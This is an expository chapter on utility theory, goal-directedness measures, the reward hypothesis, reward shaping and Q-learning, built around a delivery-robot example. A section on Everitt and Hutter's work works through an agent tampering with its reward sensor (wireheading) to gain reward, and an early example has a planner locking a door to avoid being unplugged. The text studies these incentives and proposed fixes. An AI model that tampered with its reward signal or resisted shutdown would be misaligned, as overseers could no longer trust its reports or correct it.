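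Over T steps, π gets a return of T. Any sequence of actions that departs from π k times gets T − 2k, so π is optimal whatever it does.

A robot could have its motors wired to a clock, so that it twitches once a second and does nothing else. It has no map or model, and it doesn't respond to its surroundings. With a reward of +1 for each twitch and −1 for anything else, it earns 1,000 over 1,000 steps. A robot that stopped for 20 steps to deliver a parcel would earn only 960. Twitching is therefore the best policy under this reward, and the robot that only twitches counts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, because it doesn't respond to offers.

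The construction can fail if actions change how long the process lasts. Suppose somebody will unplug the robot after step 100 unless it spends 10 steps locking the door. Locking the door earns 990 − 10 = 980, while twitching until the end earns only 100, so always twitching is no longer optimal. We can fix this by scoring whole histories, with 1 for a history in which every action matches the policy and 0 for any other. The robot then scores 1 if it twitches until someone unplugs it and 0 if it locks the door.

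The difference between these functions matters for predicting what a machine will do. A planner that used the summed reward would lock the door to protect its future twitches. The wired robot does nothing when someone reaches for the plug. "Maximises twitching" describes what it does when undisturbed, and anyone who predicted from this that it would defend its power supply would be mistaking a description of its behaviour for part of its program.

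In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez replies to Shah and reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. Fernandez accepts that the argument is technically sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera also observe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories of actions.

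The same freedom undermines the money pump argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip. The pizza buyer might likewise enjoy the swaps and think them worth a penny. The swaps are a loss only if we assume that the buyer cares about the final slice and the money but not about the swaps themselves.

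If a utility function may score anything at all, the coherence argument's conclusion that capable agents maximise expected utility is true but predicts nothing. The conclusion does predict something if the function may score only results such as slices and pennies, but then someone has to show that the agent cares about such results. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the related point that these arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

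The best available answer comes from how people train AI systems. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, using a numerical reward that in most tasks depends on results. A policy of moving in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove it, even though some utility function ranks circling first. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems from such training, but it rests on facts about training, and coherence theorems add little to it. It also leaves open whether a system trained on a designer's score comes to contain that score.

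### Limiting what the function may score

A mild ban on utility functions that refer to the policy does little to make the description informative. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that the four axioms alone allow a separate, unrelated utility for every complete history. It then adds axioms that reduce this freedom in stages, first to preferences that ignore the past when comparing futures, then to a sum of rewards, and finally to functions that depend only on where a history starts and ends. The utility function that rewards twitching passes the first two stages, since it is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current action.

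The final stage does exclude it. If twitching leaves the building unchanged, a function of start and end states gives the twitches no credit. An observer can still call the robot optimal by claiming that an undisturbed building is the best possible state, but the same function makes a brick optimal. (A function that gives every state the same number makes every policy optimal, so a useful test also has to exclude ties.)

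A restriction this strong also excludes legitimate goals. For example, the client who doesn't want the robot to run past people cares about something other than the final state. No domain seems to admit every sensible goal and exclude every silly one. A researcher therefore has to propose a domain, such as parcels and arrival times, and defend it with evidence about the particular system.

### Descriptions shorter than the policy

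Another remedy is to allow any utility function but judge the description by its usefulness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance.

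A utility function can be useful if it describes an agent's behaviour much more briefly than the policy does. For a route finder in a town with 1,000 junctions, a table of the first turn for every start and destination would have about a million entries. A map with a few thousand travel times and the instruction "take the quickest route" reproduces the whole table. The triviality construction always fails this test because its utility function has to contain the policy in order to reward it, which makes it longer than the policy alone.

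Orseau and colleagues (2018) formalized this idea. They compared two hypotheses about an observed system, that it is an agent or that it is "just a device", and gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out two weaknesses in the approach. One is that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, its policy is already too short to compress further. For example, the delivery robot's whole policy takes two lines, while the goal description needs five utilities and the probabilities for the door and the parcel. The test would therefore reject the goal even for the robot that has all those numbers in memory and uses them.

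The other weakness of compression is that it is based only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its position is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nothing about the rock depends on the flow.

### Changing the circumstances

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximise profit, however, would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

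Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse switches to the left after enough trials to learn this, then its choice depended on where the cheese was. If the experimenter instead alters the ice so that the mouse usually slips, a mouse that is after the cheese should choose the direction away from it.

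Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm. It records which other rules change when an experimenter changes the rule behind each variable, and infers from the pattern which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions. They prove that the algorithm is correct under stated assumptions, including that the experimenter can measure and set the rules.

The test distinguishes the two delivery robots that look identical in ordinary use. If both learn that the door is now open only half the time, the robot that calculates switches to the long way, while the robot with two stored lines doesn't.

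But the engineer who wrote those two lines would have written different ones for a different door, so the robot and the engineer together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They also say that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy with frozen parameters generally isn't an agent by their definition, while the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The frozen policy is still an agent in the looser textbook sense.

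How much a system has to adapt is less clear. If the stored policy had a third line, "if a sign says the door is often locked, take the long way", the robot would pass a test with that sign but fail one with a slippery floor. Kenton and colleagues' definition is best read as a test of influence on particular variables, here the time of arrival, under particular changes. The twitching robot fails this test for every variable and every change.

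### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choice d in situation s is

P(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

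where the sum runs over the available choices d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the predicted choices are random, and as β grows they concentrate on the best option. MEG uses whichever β predicts the observed behaviour best, takes the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual choices, and subtracts the same average for random guessing.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gets an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is its MEG with respect to cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utility function changes neither score, because halving β cancels the change.

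A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. No value of β makes the model predict its choices better than a coin flip, so its MEG with respect to cheese is 0. This is correct, but it depends on the cheese's location varying. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69 and appear to pursue cheese as much as the first mouse does, so MEG alone doesn't solve the problem of the rock.

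The triviality problem also returns if U can reward the movement itself. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 when the utility function is "going left". For systems with unknown goals, such as a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The meaning of a high score depends on the class, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes functions that reward each action directly.

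A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, since its choices are just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score. The maximum MEG also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a high score in a large problem may reflect more evidence rather than a stronger goal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) instead measures how fully a language model uses its abilities on a given task. The researchers give the model a task, such as building a tower of blocks, and separately estimate the abilities the task needs, such as measuring a block's height. They then compare the model's performance with what full use of those abilities would achieve. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that measures blocks badly may build a poor tower and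 still score 1 if it did its best, while a skilled model that stops early scores lower. A score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged the model's abilities. Because the researchers choose the task, they don't have to search through possible utility functions, but a low score doesn't show whether the model was pursuing some other goal or none.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) also starts from goals that somebody supplies. It defines an agent by how reliably it achieves goals up to a certain complexity, compared with the best possible agent, and allows a fixed rate of failure. The definition omits the rationality axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, on the grounds that current agents don't satisfy them. Under this definition, a system can be good at achieving goals without having a consistent utility function across them.

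All these measures rely on behaviour, so they can support the claim that U describes a system's choices but are weaker evidence that the system contains U. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the models' internal representations, and cites earlier work that found signs of forward planning inside language models. For the delivery robot, an engineer can test whether it uses a stored utility by editing the value and checking whether the route changes. In a trained network the numbers are unlabelled, so researchers first have to find out whether any of them function as utilities.

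## When a utility can be written as a sum of rewards

An engineer who wants to train the delivery robot by trial and error has to give it a reward at each step. This was easy with the five endings, because every reward could be zero except the last, which equalled the utility of the ending. A utility function on whole histories is harder to divide among the steps, because the value of a step may depend on what happened long before it.

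In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis: every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling's team set out to find exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for.

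### From histories to steps

Any goal that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms has a utility function u on histories, and rewards follow from it at once. Write h·t for the history h with one more step t at the end, where a step is an observation and the action that follows it. Then give the step the reward

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Each step's reward is the change in utility that the step causes. If we add up these changes along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty history. We can set the utility of the empty history to 0.

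In this sense, the reward hypothesis is true of every goal that satisfies the four axioms. But the reward depends on h, so whoever assigns it has to remember everything that has happened. If the robot's history can continue in five ways at each step, there are nearly ten million histories of ten steps, and each could need its own reward. Standard reinforcement learning methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

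A Markov reward exists only if preferences satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose two histories, A and B, could lie ahead of the robot, and it may first have to wait a minute for a lift. Under this axiom, the wait multiplies the difference in utility between A and B by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the first step, here the wait, but not on A or B.

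The axiom expresses this as a comparison of lotteries. With γ = 1, a coin toss decides between A and B, and one of the two histories will begin with the wait. The client must not care which one, even if A is far better than B. With γ = 0.5, a two-thirds chance of waiting and then getting A, with B otherwise, must be as good as a two-thirds chance of waiting and then getting B, with A otherwise.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards and discounts such that

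u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is now the first step, h is the rest of the history and the empty history has a utility of 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the familiar discounted return, except that the discount may differ from step to step. The client's preferences determine the discount, so an engineer who picks γ = 0.99 because it makes training stable may be changing the goal.

The rewards are unique except for their unit. Adding a constant to every outcome's utility changed nothing, but adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, because longer histories contain more rewards. In the delivery problem, the long way takes one step, while the short cut takes two if the door is open and one if it is locked, for an average of 1.8. If the engineer subtracts 0.2 from every reward, the long way is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the short cut is worth 0.74 − 0.36 = 0.38,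 so the robot now goes the long way.

### Two parcels

Suppose the client is waiting for two halves of a machine in separate parcels. Having both is worth 1, and having one or neither is worth 0. Let d be the step "deliver a parcel". The formula gives u(d) = r(d) + γ(d) × 0 = r(d) for a single delivery, so r(d) must be 0. For two deliveries it then gives

u(d·d) = r(d) + γ(d)u(d) = 0 + γ(d) × 0 = 0,

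although the client values this history at 1. Changing the discount doesn't help, because it multiplies zero.

The client's preferences are easy to understand, satisfy the four original axioms, and violate only γ-indifference. One delivery is no better than none, but once the robot has made one delivery, a second is much better than no more. The difference in utility goes from 0 to 1, and no factor multiplied by 0 gives 1.

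The engineer can fix this by adding a parcel counter to the observation. "Deliver with the counter at 0" and "deliver with the counter at 1" are now different steps, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the two deliveries add up to 1. Bowling and colleagues' result also covers goals defined on the designer's observations, so the counter could be in the engineer's office, where the robot can't see it. The robot would still do better if it could see the counter. If each trip uses battery, the robot could use the counter to tell whether the next parcel completes the machine or is an unneeded spare.

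Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences depend on it. If the state contains the whole history, a Markov reward can express any utility function, but the learner almost never visits the same state twice. The two-parcel goal requires adding only one small number to the state. How well a goal suits reinforcement learning therefore depends largely on how much of the past its rewards must take into account.

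### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from behaviour instead of histories. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only a Markov reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. A reward expresses the task if the values or returns it produces from the starting state match what Alice wants. For each kind of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

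On a grid where the state is the robot's square, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies (always north, always east and so on). No Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state, as when a robot should turn left at one of two junctions and right at the other, in either order. For left-right to beat left-left, turning right at the second junction must be worth more than turning left, but for right-left to beat right-right, it must be worth less. A reward that depends only on the junction and the turn can't satisfy both conditions.

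This doesn't contradict the argument that every policy maximises some reward, because the problem arises only when Alice accepts several policies but rejects mixtures of them. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to γ-indifference, and it disappears if the state also records the last move. Abel and colleagues' other type of example uses policies that differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, and no utility function on histories can rank one above another either.

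Abel and colleagues also found a way to check whether rewards can express a task. Their algorithm takes a set of acceptable policies and computes how often each one visits each state. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbouring policies. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, and the algorithm either returns suitable rewards or reports that there are none. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. A learner trained on the computed reward soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learner learned slightly different behaviour.

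They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these settings some sets were inexpressible, and the number rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people set, so the proportions don't show how often engineers will meet the problem. A result that matters more in practice is that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both, so Alice may need to know where Bob will work before she can choose his rewards.

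### Rewards that multiply

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with a weaker axiom than γ-indifference. Their memorylessness axiom requires only that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Together with the original four axioms, it gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, including one above 1.

Suppose the robot can spend its first step either delivering a letter, worth 1, or fetching a trailer, which is worth nothing but multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 4. It then delivers either a large parcel worth 2 or a small one worth 1. Taken separately, the letter is better than the trailer and the large parcel is better than the small one. But the letter followed by the large parcel is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and the trailer followed by the small parcel is worth 4 × 1 = 4. A plain sum of rewards can't produce this ranking unless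 the state records whether the robot has the trailer, because choosing the better option at each step always gives a higher sum. The two-parcel client violates even memorylessness, so adding a multiplier isn't enough to represent that case.

A multiplier below 1 acts as a discount and has the same effect on expected utility as a risk that the process will stop. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance, after each step, that no more rewards will come. To remove the multipliers, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which each part of a history can be improved without regard to the others.

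The strongest axiom applies when only the result matters, as in chess, tennis or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating or diving. The utility of going from state s to state s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ(s) is a number called the potential of state s.

### Reward shaping

A reward that arrives only at the end of a trip gives a learner little guidance, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can accidentally change the goal. Using differences in potential as the added rewards avoids this problem.

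Suppose the engineer gives the delivery robot a bonus of 0.2 for setting out on the long way. If the robot keeps the bonus, the long way is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is more than the short cut's 0.74. The engineer meant the bonus as encouragement, but it has reversed the choice even though the client's utilities haven't changed.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The engineer gives each state a potential Φ and adds

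γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let "on the long way" be a state with a potential of 0.2, and give every other state a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot gets 0.2 when it enters the long way and loses 0.2 when it arrives at the desk. The long way is worth 0.6 again. For any set of potentials, the intermediate terms cancel, so a trip's total changes by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. If all endings have a potential of 0, every policy from the start gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

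Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner training for a marathon who sets a daily goal of beating yesterday's time. If the runner only values improvement and doesn't mind getting slower, the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again, for ever. A robot that gets a bonus of 0.1 for every metre it moves towards the desk, and no penalty for moving away, has the same problem. It can earn 1.1 by moving back and forth until it has covered a total of eleven metres towards the desk, which is more than the 1 it would get for an early delivery. If the bonus were a difference in potential, the robot would lose 0.1 for every metre it moved away.

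Potentials can also help a robot identify good actions sooner. Suppose the engineer sets the potential of the start to 0.74 and of the hall to 0.9, which are their true values. The immediate reward for the long way is then 0.6 − 0.74 = −0.14. For the short cut it is 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16 if the door is open and 0.1 − 0.74 = −0.64 if it is locked, which averages 0. In the hall, walking earns 0 and running earns −0.4 on average. A robot that considered only the next reward would now choose the best action every time. The engineer had to solve the problem to find these potentials, but a rough guess can still speed up learning, and a bad guess doesn't change which policy is best.

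Abel and Ho compare potential-based shaping to turning an active sentence into a passive one, which changes the form but keeps the meaning. A list of rewards can therefore be a poor guide to a goal. Someone who saw the bonus for entering the long way, but not its later withdrawal, would misjudge the robot's goal.

### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. They proposed that intelligence, including abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should have a separate reward for each thing that matters, rather than a single number.

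Silver and colleagues argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans, scored for speed and care as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). For any split of a total weight of 1 between speed and care, one of the extreme plans gets at least 0.5, while the balanced plan gets 0.4. A client who judges each plan by its worse score would choose the balanced plan.

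This example is an objection to weighted sums, not to single numbers. If the engineer gives one reward at the end of each trip, equal to the lower of the trip's two scores, the balanced plan gets the highest reward. The objection is stronger if the client judges long-run averages. Alternating between the two extreme plans averages 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for care, which is better than the balanced plan, even though the lower score of each extreme plan is 0. No utility function on single trips can represent this preference, because it ranks a mixture of two equally bad options above either one, which violates independence.

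Vamplew and colleagues also mention absolute priorities, such as the client's rule that breakage comes before speed, which no single utility number can represent. They argue too that an agent that records rewards for speed and care separately can work out new behaviour quickly when the client's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only received the total has no record of the parts. That is a good reason to keep the rewards separate, even when one number could express the client's current goal.

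They also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but the animals it produces have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which operate on different time scales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. This is evidence that brains use several signals, but weaker evidence that one signal couldn't represent the same trade-offs, since a reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

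Silver and colleagues also included risk-averse aims among those that one number can represent. They are right about the person who preferred £400 for certain to a coin flip for £1,000, since a curved utility of money can represent that preference, but not about a client who subtracts a penalty for variance from the average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of whatever chance gave makes the total exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent has to remember the first result to do this. Bowling and colleagues add that result to the state, which allows a Markov reward to make this policy optimal. But ranking all policies by average minus a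 penalty for variance still violates independence.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has assumed that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should check whether it does. Completeness, for instance, may not hold for a goal that involves both happiness and justice.

The alternatives to Markov rewards also fail to express some preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several. Long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only once, so it can't rank a robot that makes a single delivery and then idles forever above one that only idles. Temporal logic, which states conditions such as "the parcel eventually arrives", can express that preference. But in a deterministic environment it only sorts deterministic policies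 into those that meet the condition and those that don't, so it can't rank three of them from best to worst.

### The reward agent and the utility agent

So far the rewards have always reached the robot exactly as the engineer intended. In practice a sensor or a program delivers them, and the robot may be able to interfere with it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use this possibility to distinguish two kinds of agent. Let B(s | a) be the probability that the agent gives to reaching state s after action a, and B(r | s) the probability that it gives to observing reward r in that state. A reward agent chooses the action with the highest value of

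Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r,

summed over states and rewards. A utility agent has a utility function u on states and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ B(s | a) u(s).

Suppose a sensor at the client's desk normally reports the utility of each delivery, and the robot can alter it so that it always reads 1. Altering the sensor takes so long that the parcel arrives very late.

| Plan | Value for the reward agent | Value for the utility agent |
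|---|---|---|
| Short cut, then walk | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Long way | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alter the sensor | 1 | 0.1 |

The reward agent alters the sensor, while the utility agent takes the short cut. If the alteration might fail and leave the sensor accurate, the reward agent still attempts it when the chance of success is above about 71%. If altering the sensor were impossible, the two agents would act identically.

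Both agents maximise expected utility, but the reward agent's utility depends on its own sensor readings, while the utility agent's depends on the state of the parcel. Tampering with the reward signal is called wireheading. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward agent to a person who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that offers pleasant delusions, and the utility agent to a person who wouldn't. Their reward agent plans by predicting and comparing future rewards. Whether a network trained on reward works this way is a separate question.

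A utility agent is harder to build than a reward agent because someone has to write down u. The function has to take the agent's own representation of the world as input, and if the agent is a neural network, its designers may not know which part of that representation stands for the parcel. Rewards avoid this problem because the client only has to rate each delivery.

Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They show that an agent that simply maximises the utility it expects to infer from its rewards makes the same choices as the reward agent, because it concludes from a reading of 1 that the result was good. They therefore let the agent consider an action only if the probability it gives each reading matches the probability that reading would have if it reflected true utility. A robot that plans to alter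 the sensor is almost certain of a reading of 1, but it may give only a 5% chance that the client will actually be delighted by a very late parcel. The two probabilities differ, so the robot rules the action out.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, the quantity this restricted agent maximises does not depend on the sensor reading. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the agent's two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and they leave open how to build an agent whose probabilities reliably meet this condition.

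### General utilities for AIXI

Hutter's best-known theoretical agent, AIXI, maximises reward in unknown environments, using a mixture of predictions from all computable hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace its sum of rewards with a more general utility function on histories, so the environment has to supply only observations, not rewards. They hope that goals a user can specify separately will be useful for AI alignment.

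When the future is endless, there may be no best policy, a difficulty that the finite delivery problem didn't have. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth 0, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, and they show that an optimal policy then always exists. Continuity here means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility, which is different from the continuity axiom for lotteries. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are continuous in this sense. For example, if each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the first 20 steps contributes less than a millionth of the largest possible total.

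A utility function must also assign a value to interrupted histories, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point. One interpretation is that the agent dies. The usual sum of rewards then treats death as a state in which the agent receives 0 forever, so an agent whose rewards are all negative would do best to die as soon as possible. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a missing prediction could instead mean ignorance about what comes next. They study a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

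Whether the end of the predictions means death or ignorance can change what the agent should choose. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Always acting safely has a value of 1. If the end of the predictions means death, there is no further reward, and always taking the risk has a value of only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, so the agent should take it.

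## How a reinforcement learner maximises reward

The delivery robot in this section doesn't know how often the door is open or what each outcome is worth to the client. It can only make trips and, after each one, receive a reward equal to the outcome's utility. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook describes this as decision-theoretic planning without specified transition and reward models. The robot has to find a policy with a high expected return.

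### The Bellman equation

Working backwards through the delivery problem used a relation between neighbouring values, which Richard Bellman's equation states in general. If Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over everything that might follow. For the short cut, with no discount, the right-hand side is the sum that gave 0.74 earlier.

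Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal values are the only ones that satisfy the equation everywhere. This lets us find mistakes in a table of values by looking one step ahead. If a table gives walking in the hall its correct value of 0.9 but gives the short cut 0.42, the two sides of the equation differ by 0.32 at the start, a gap called the Bellman error.

Value iteration removes these errors by calculating the right-hand side and copying it into the table. The robot can't do this because it doesn't know the 0.8 for the door. But each trip gives the robot one sample of what can follow an action, and the average of many samples approaches the right-hand side.

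### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the robot changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The step size η determines how far the entry moves towards the new sample. In a terminal state, the maximum is 0 because no more rewards follow.

The step size is 0.5, there is no discount, and all values start at 0. On the first trip the robot takes the short cut and finds the door open. The robot has received no reward yet, and every value in the hall is 0, so the short cut's value stays at 0. It then walks, delivers the parcel on time and gets a reward of 0.9. The value of walking rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45.

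The second trip goes the same way. Entering the hall still earns no reward, but the best value in the hall is now 0.45, so the value of the short cut rises to 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Walking then earns another 0.9, and its value rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.675. The table shows two more trips.

| After trip | Q(start, short cut) | Q(hall, walk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
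| 3 | 0.45 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.844 |

Value spreads back from the reward by one step per trip. The reward for an on-time delivery first changes the value of the last action, and the earlier action gains value only when the robot next passes from the start to the hall. Murphy shows the same thing in a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, a step size of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Moving towards the goal gets a value of 1 in the last square during the first episode, 0.9 in the middle square during the second and 0.81 in the first square during the third. Without the discount, moving away from the goal in the middle square would also be worth 1, because the agent could turn round later, and the values would give it no reason to hurry.

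A learner can also use Monte Carlo estimation, which waits until the trip ends and updates the value of each action from the return that followed it. This would have given the short cut a value of 0.45 after the first trip. But the estimate is then affected by everything that happens later in the trip, including the robot's own experiments. If the robot tries running and breaks the parcel, a Monte Carlo update lowers the value of the short cut as well as the value of running. Q-learning lowers only the value of running, because its update for the short cut uses the highest value of any action in the hall, whichever action the robot takes there.

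The door has been open on every trip so far. If it is locked on the fifth, the robot arrives very late and gets 0.1, and the short cut's value falls from 0.619 to 0.359. With a step size of 0.5, the latest trip always counts for half of the estimate, so one locked door would reduce even the short cut's correct value of 0.74 to 0.42, below the long way's 0.6. Smaller steps make the values steadier but slower to change. When the values are stored in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

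### Exploration

A robot that always chose the action with the highest value could miss the short cut. Suppose it goes the long way on its first trip. The reward of 0.6 raises that route's value to 0.3, while the short cut's value is still 0. The robot therefore keeps going the long way, and that route's value climbs towards 0.6. It never finds out that the short cut is better, because it never tries it.

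The usual remedy is to choose a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot tries the worse-looking one 5% of the time. Even after it has learned the right values, it still runs on 5% of its visits to the hall. Half of those runs break the parcel, so it breaks one parcel in every 40 visits on average. For this reason, engineers often reduce ε as training goes on.

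Another method, Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/τ), so the robot experiments more when τ is higher. With the correct values and τ = 0.1, the robot would take the long way on about 20% of trips, because the values 0.6 and 0.74 are close, but would run on less than 2% of its visits to the hall, where the gap between values is larger. Engineers can also add a bonus to the reward for actions the robot has rarely tried.

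### Adjusting the policy directly

The other main family of methods changes the policy without first learning the value of each action. The robot stores a preference θ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in state s. After a trip, a policy-gradient method changes the preferences by

θ ← θ + ηG ∇ log π(a | s),

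where G is the return that followed the action and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. This basic version is called REINFORCE.

Suppose the robot's preferences for the short cut and the long way are both 0, so it chooses each with probability 0.5. It takes the short cut and gets a return of 0.9. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the preference it acted on and −0.5 for the other. With a learning rate of 1, the preferences become 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and −0.45. The new probability of the short cut is

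exp(0.45) / (exp(0.45) + exp(−0.45)) ≈ 0.71.

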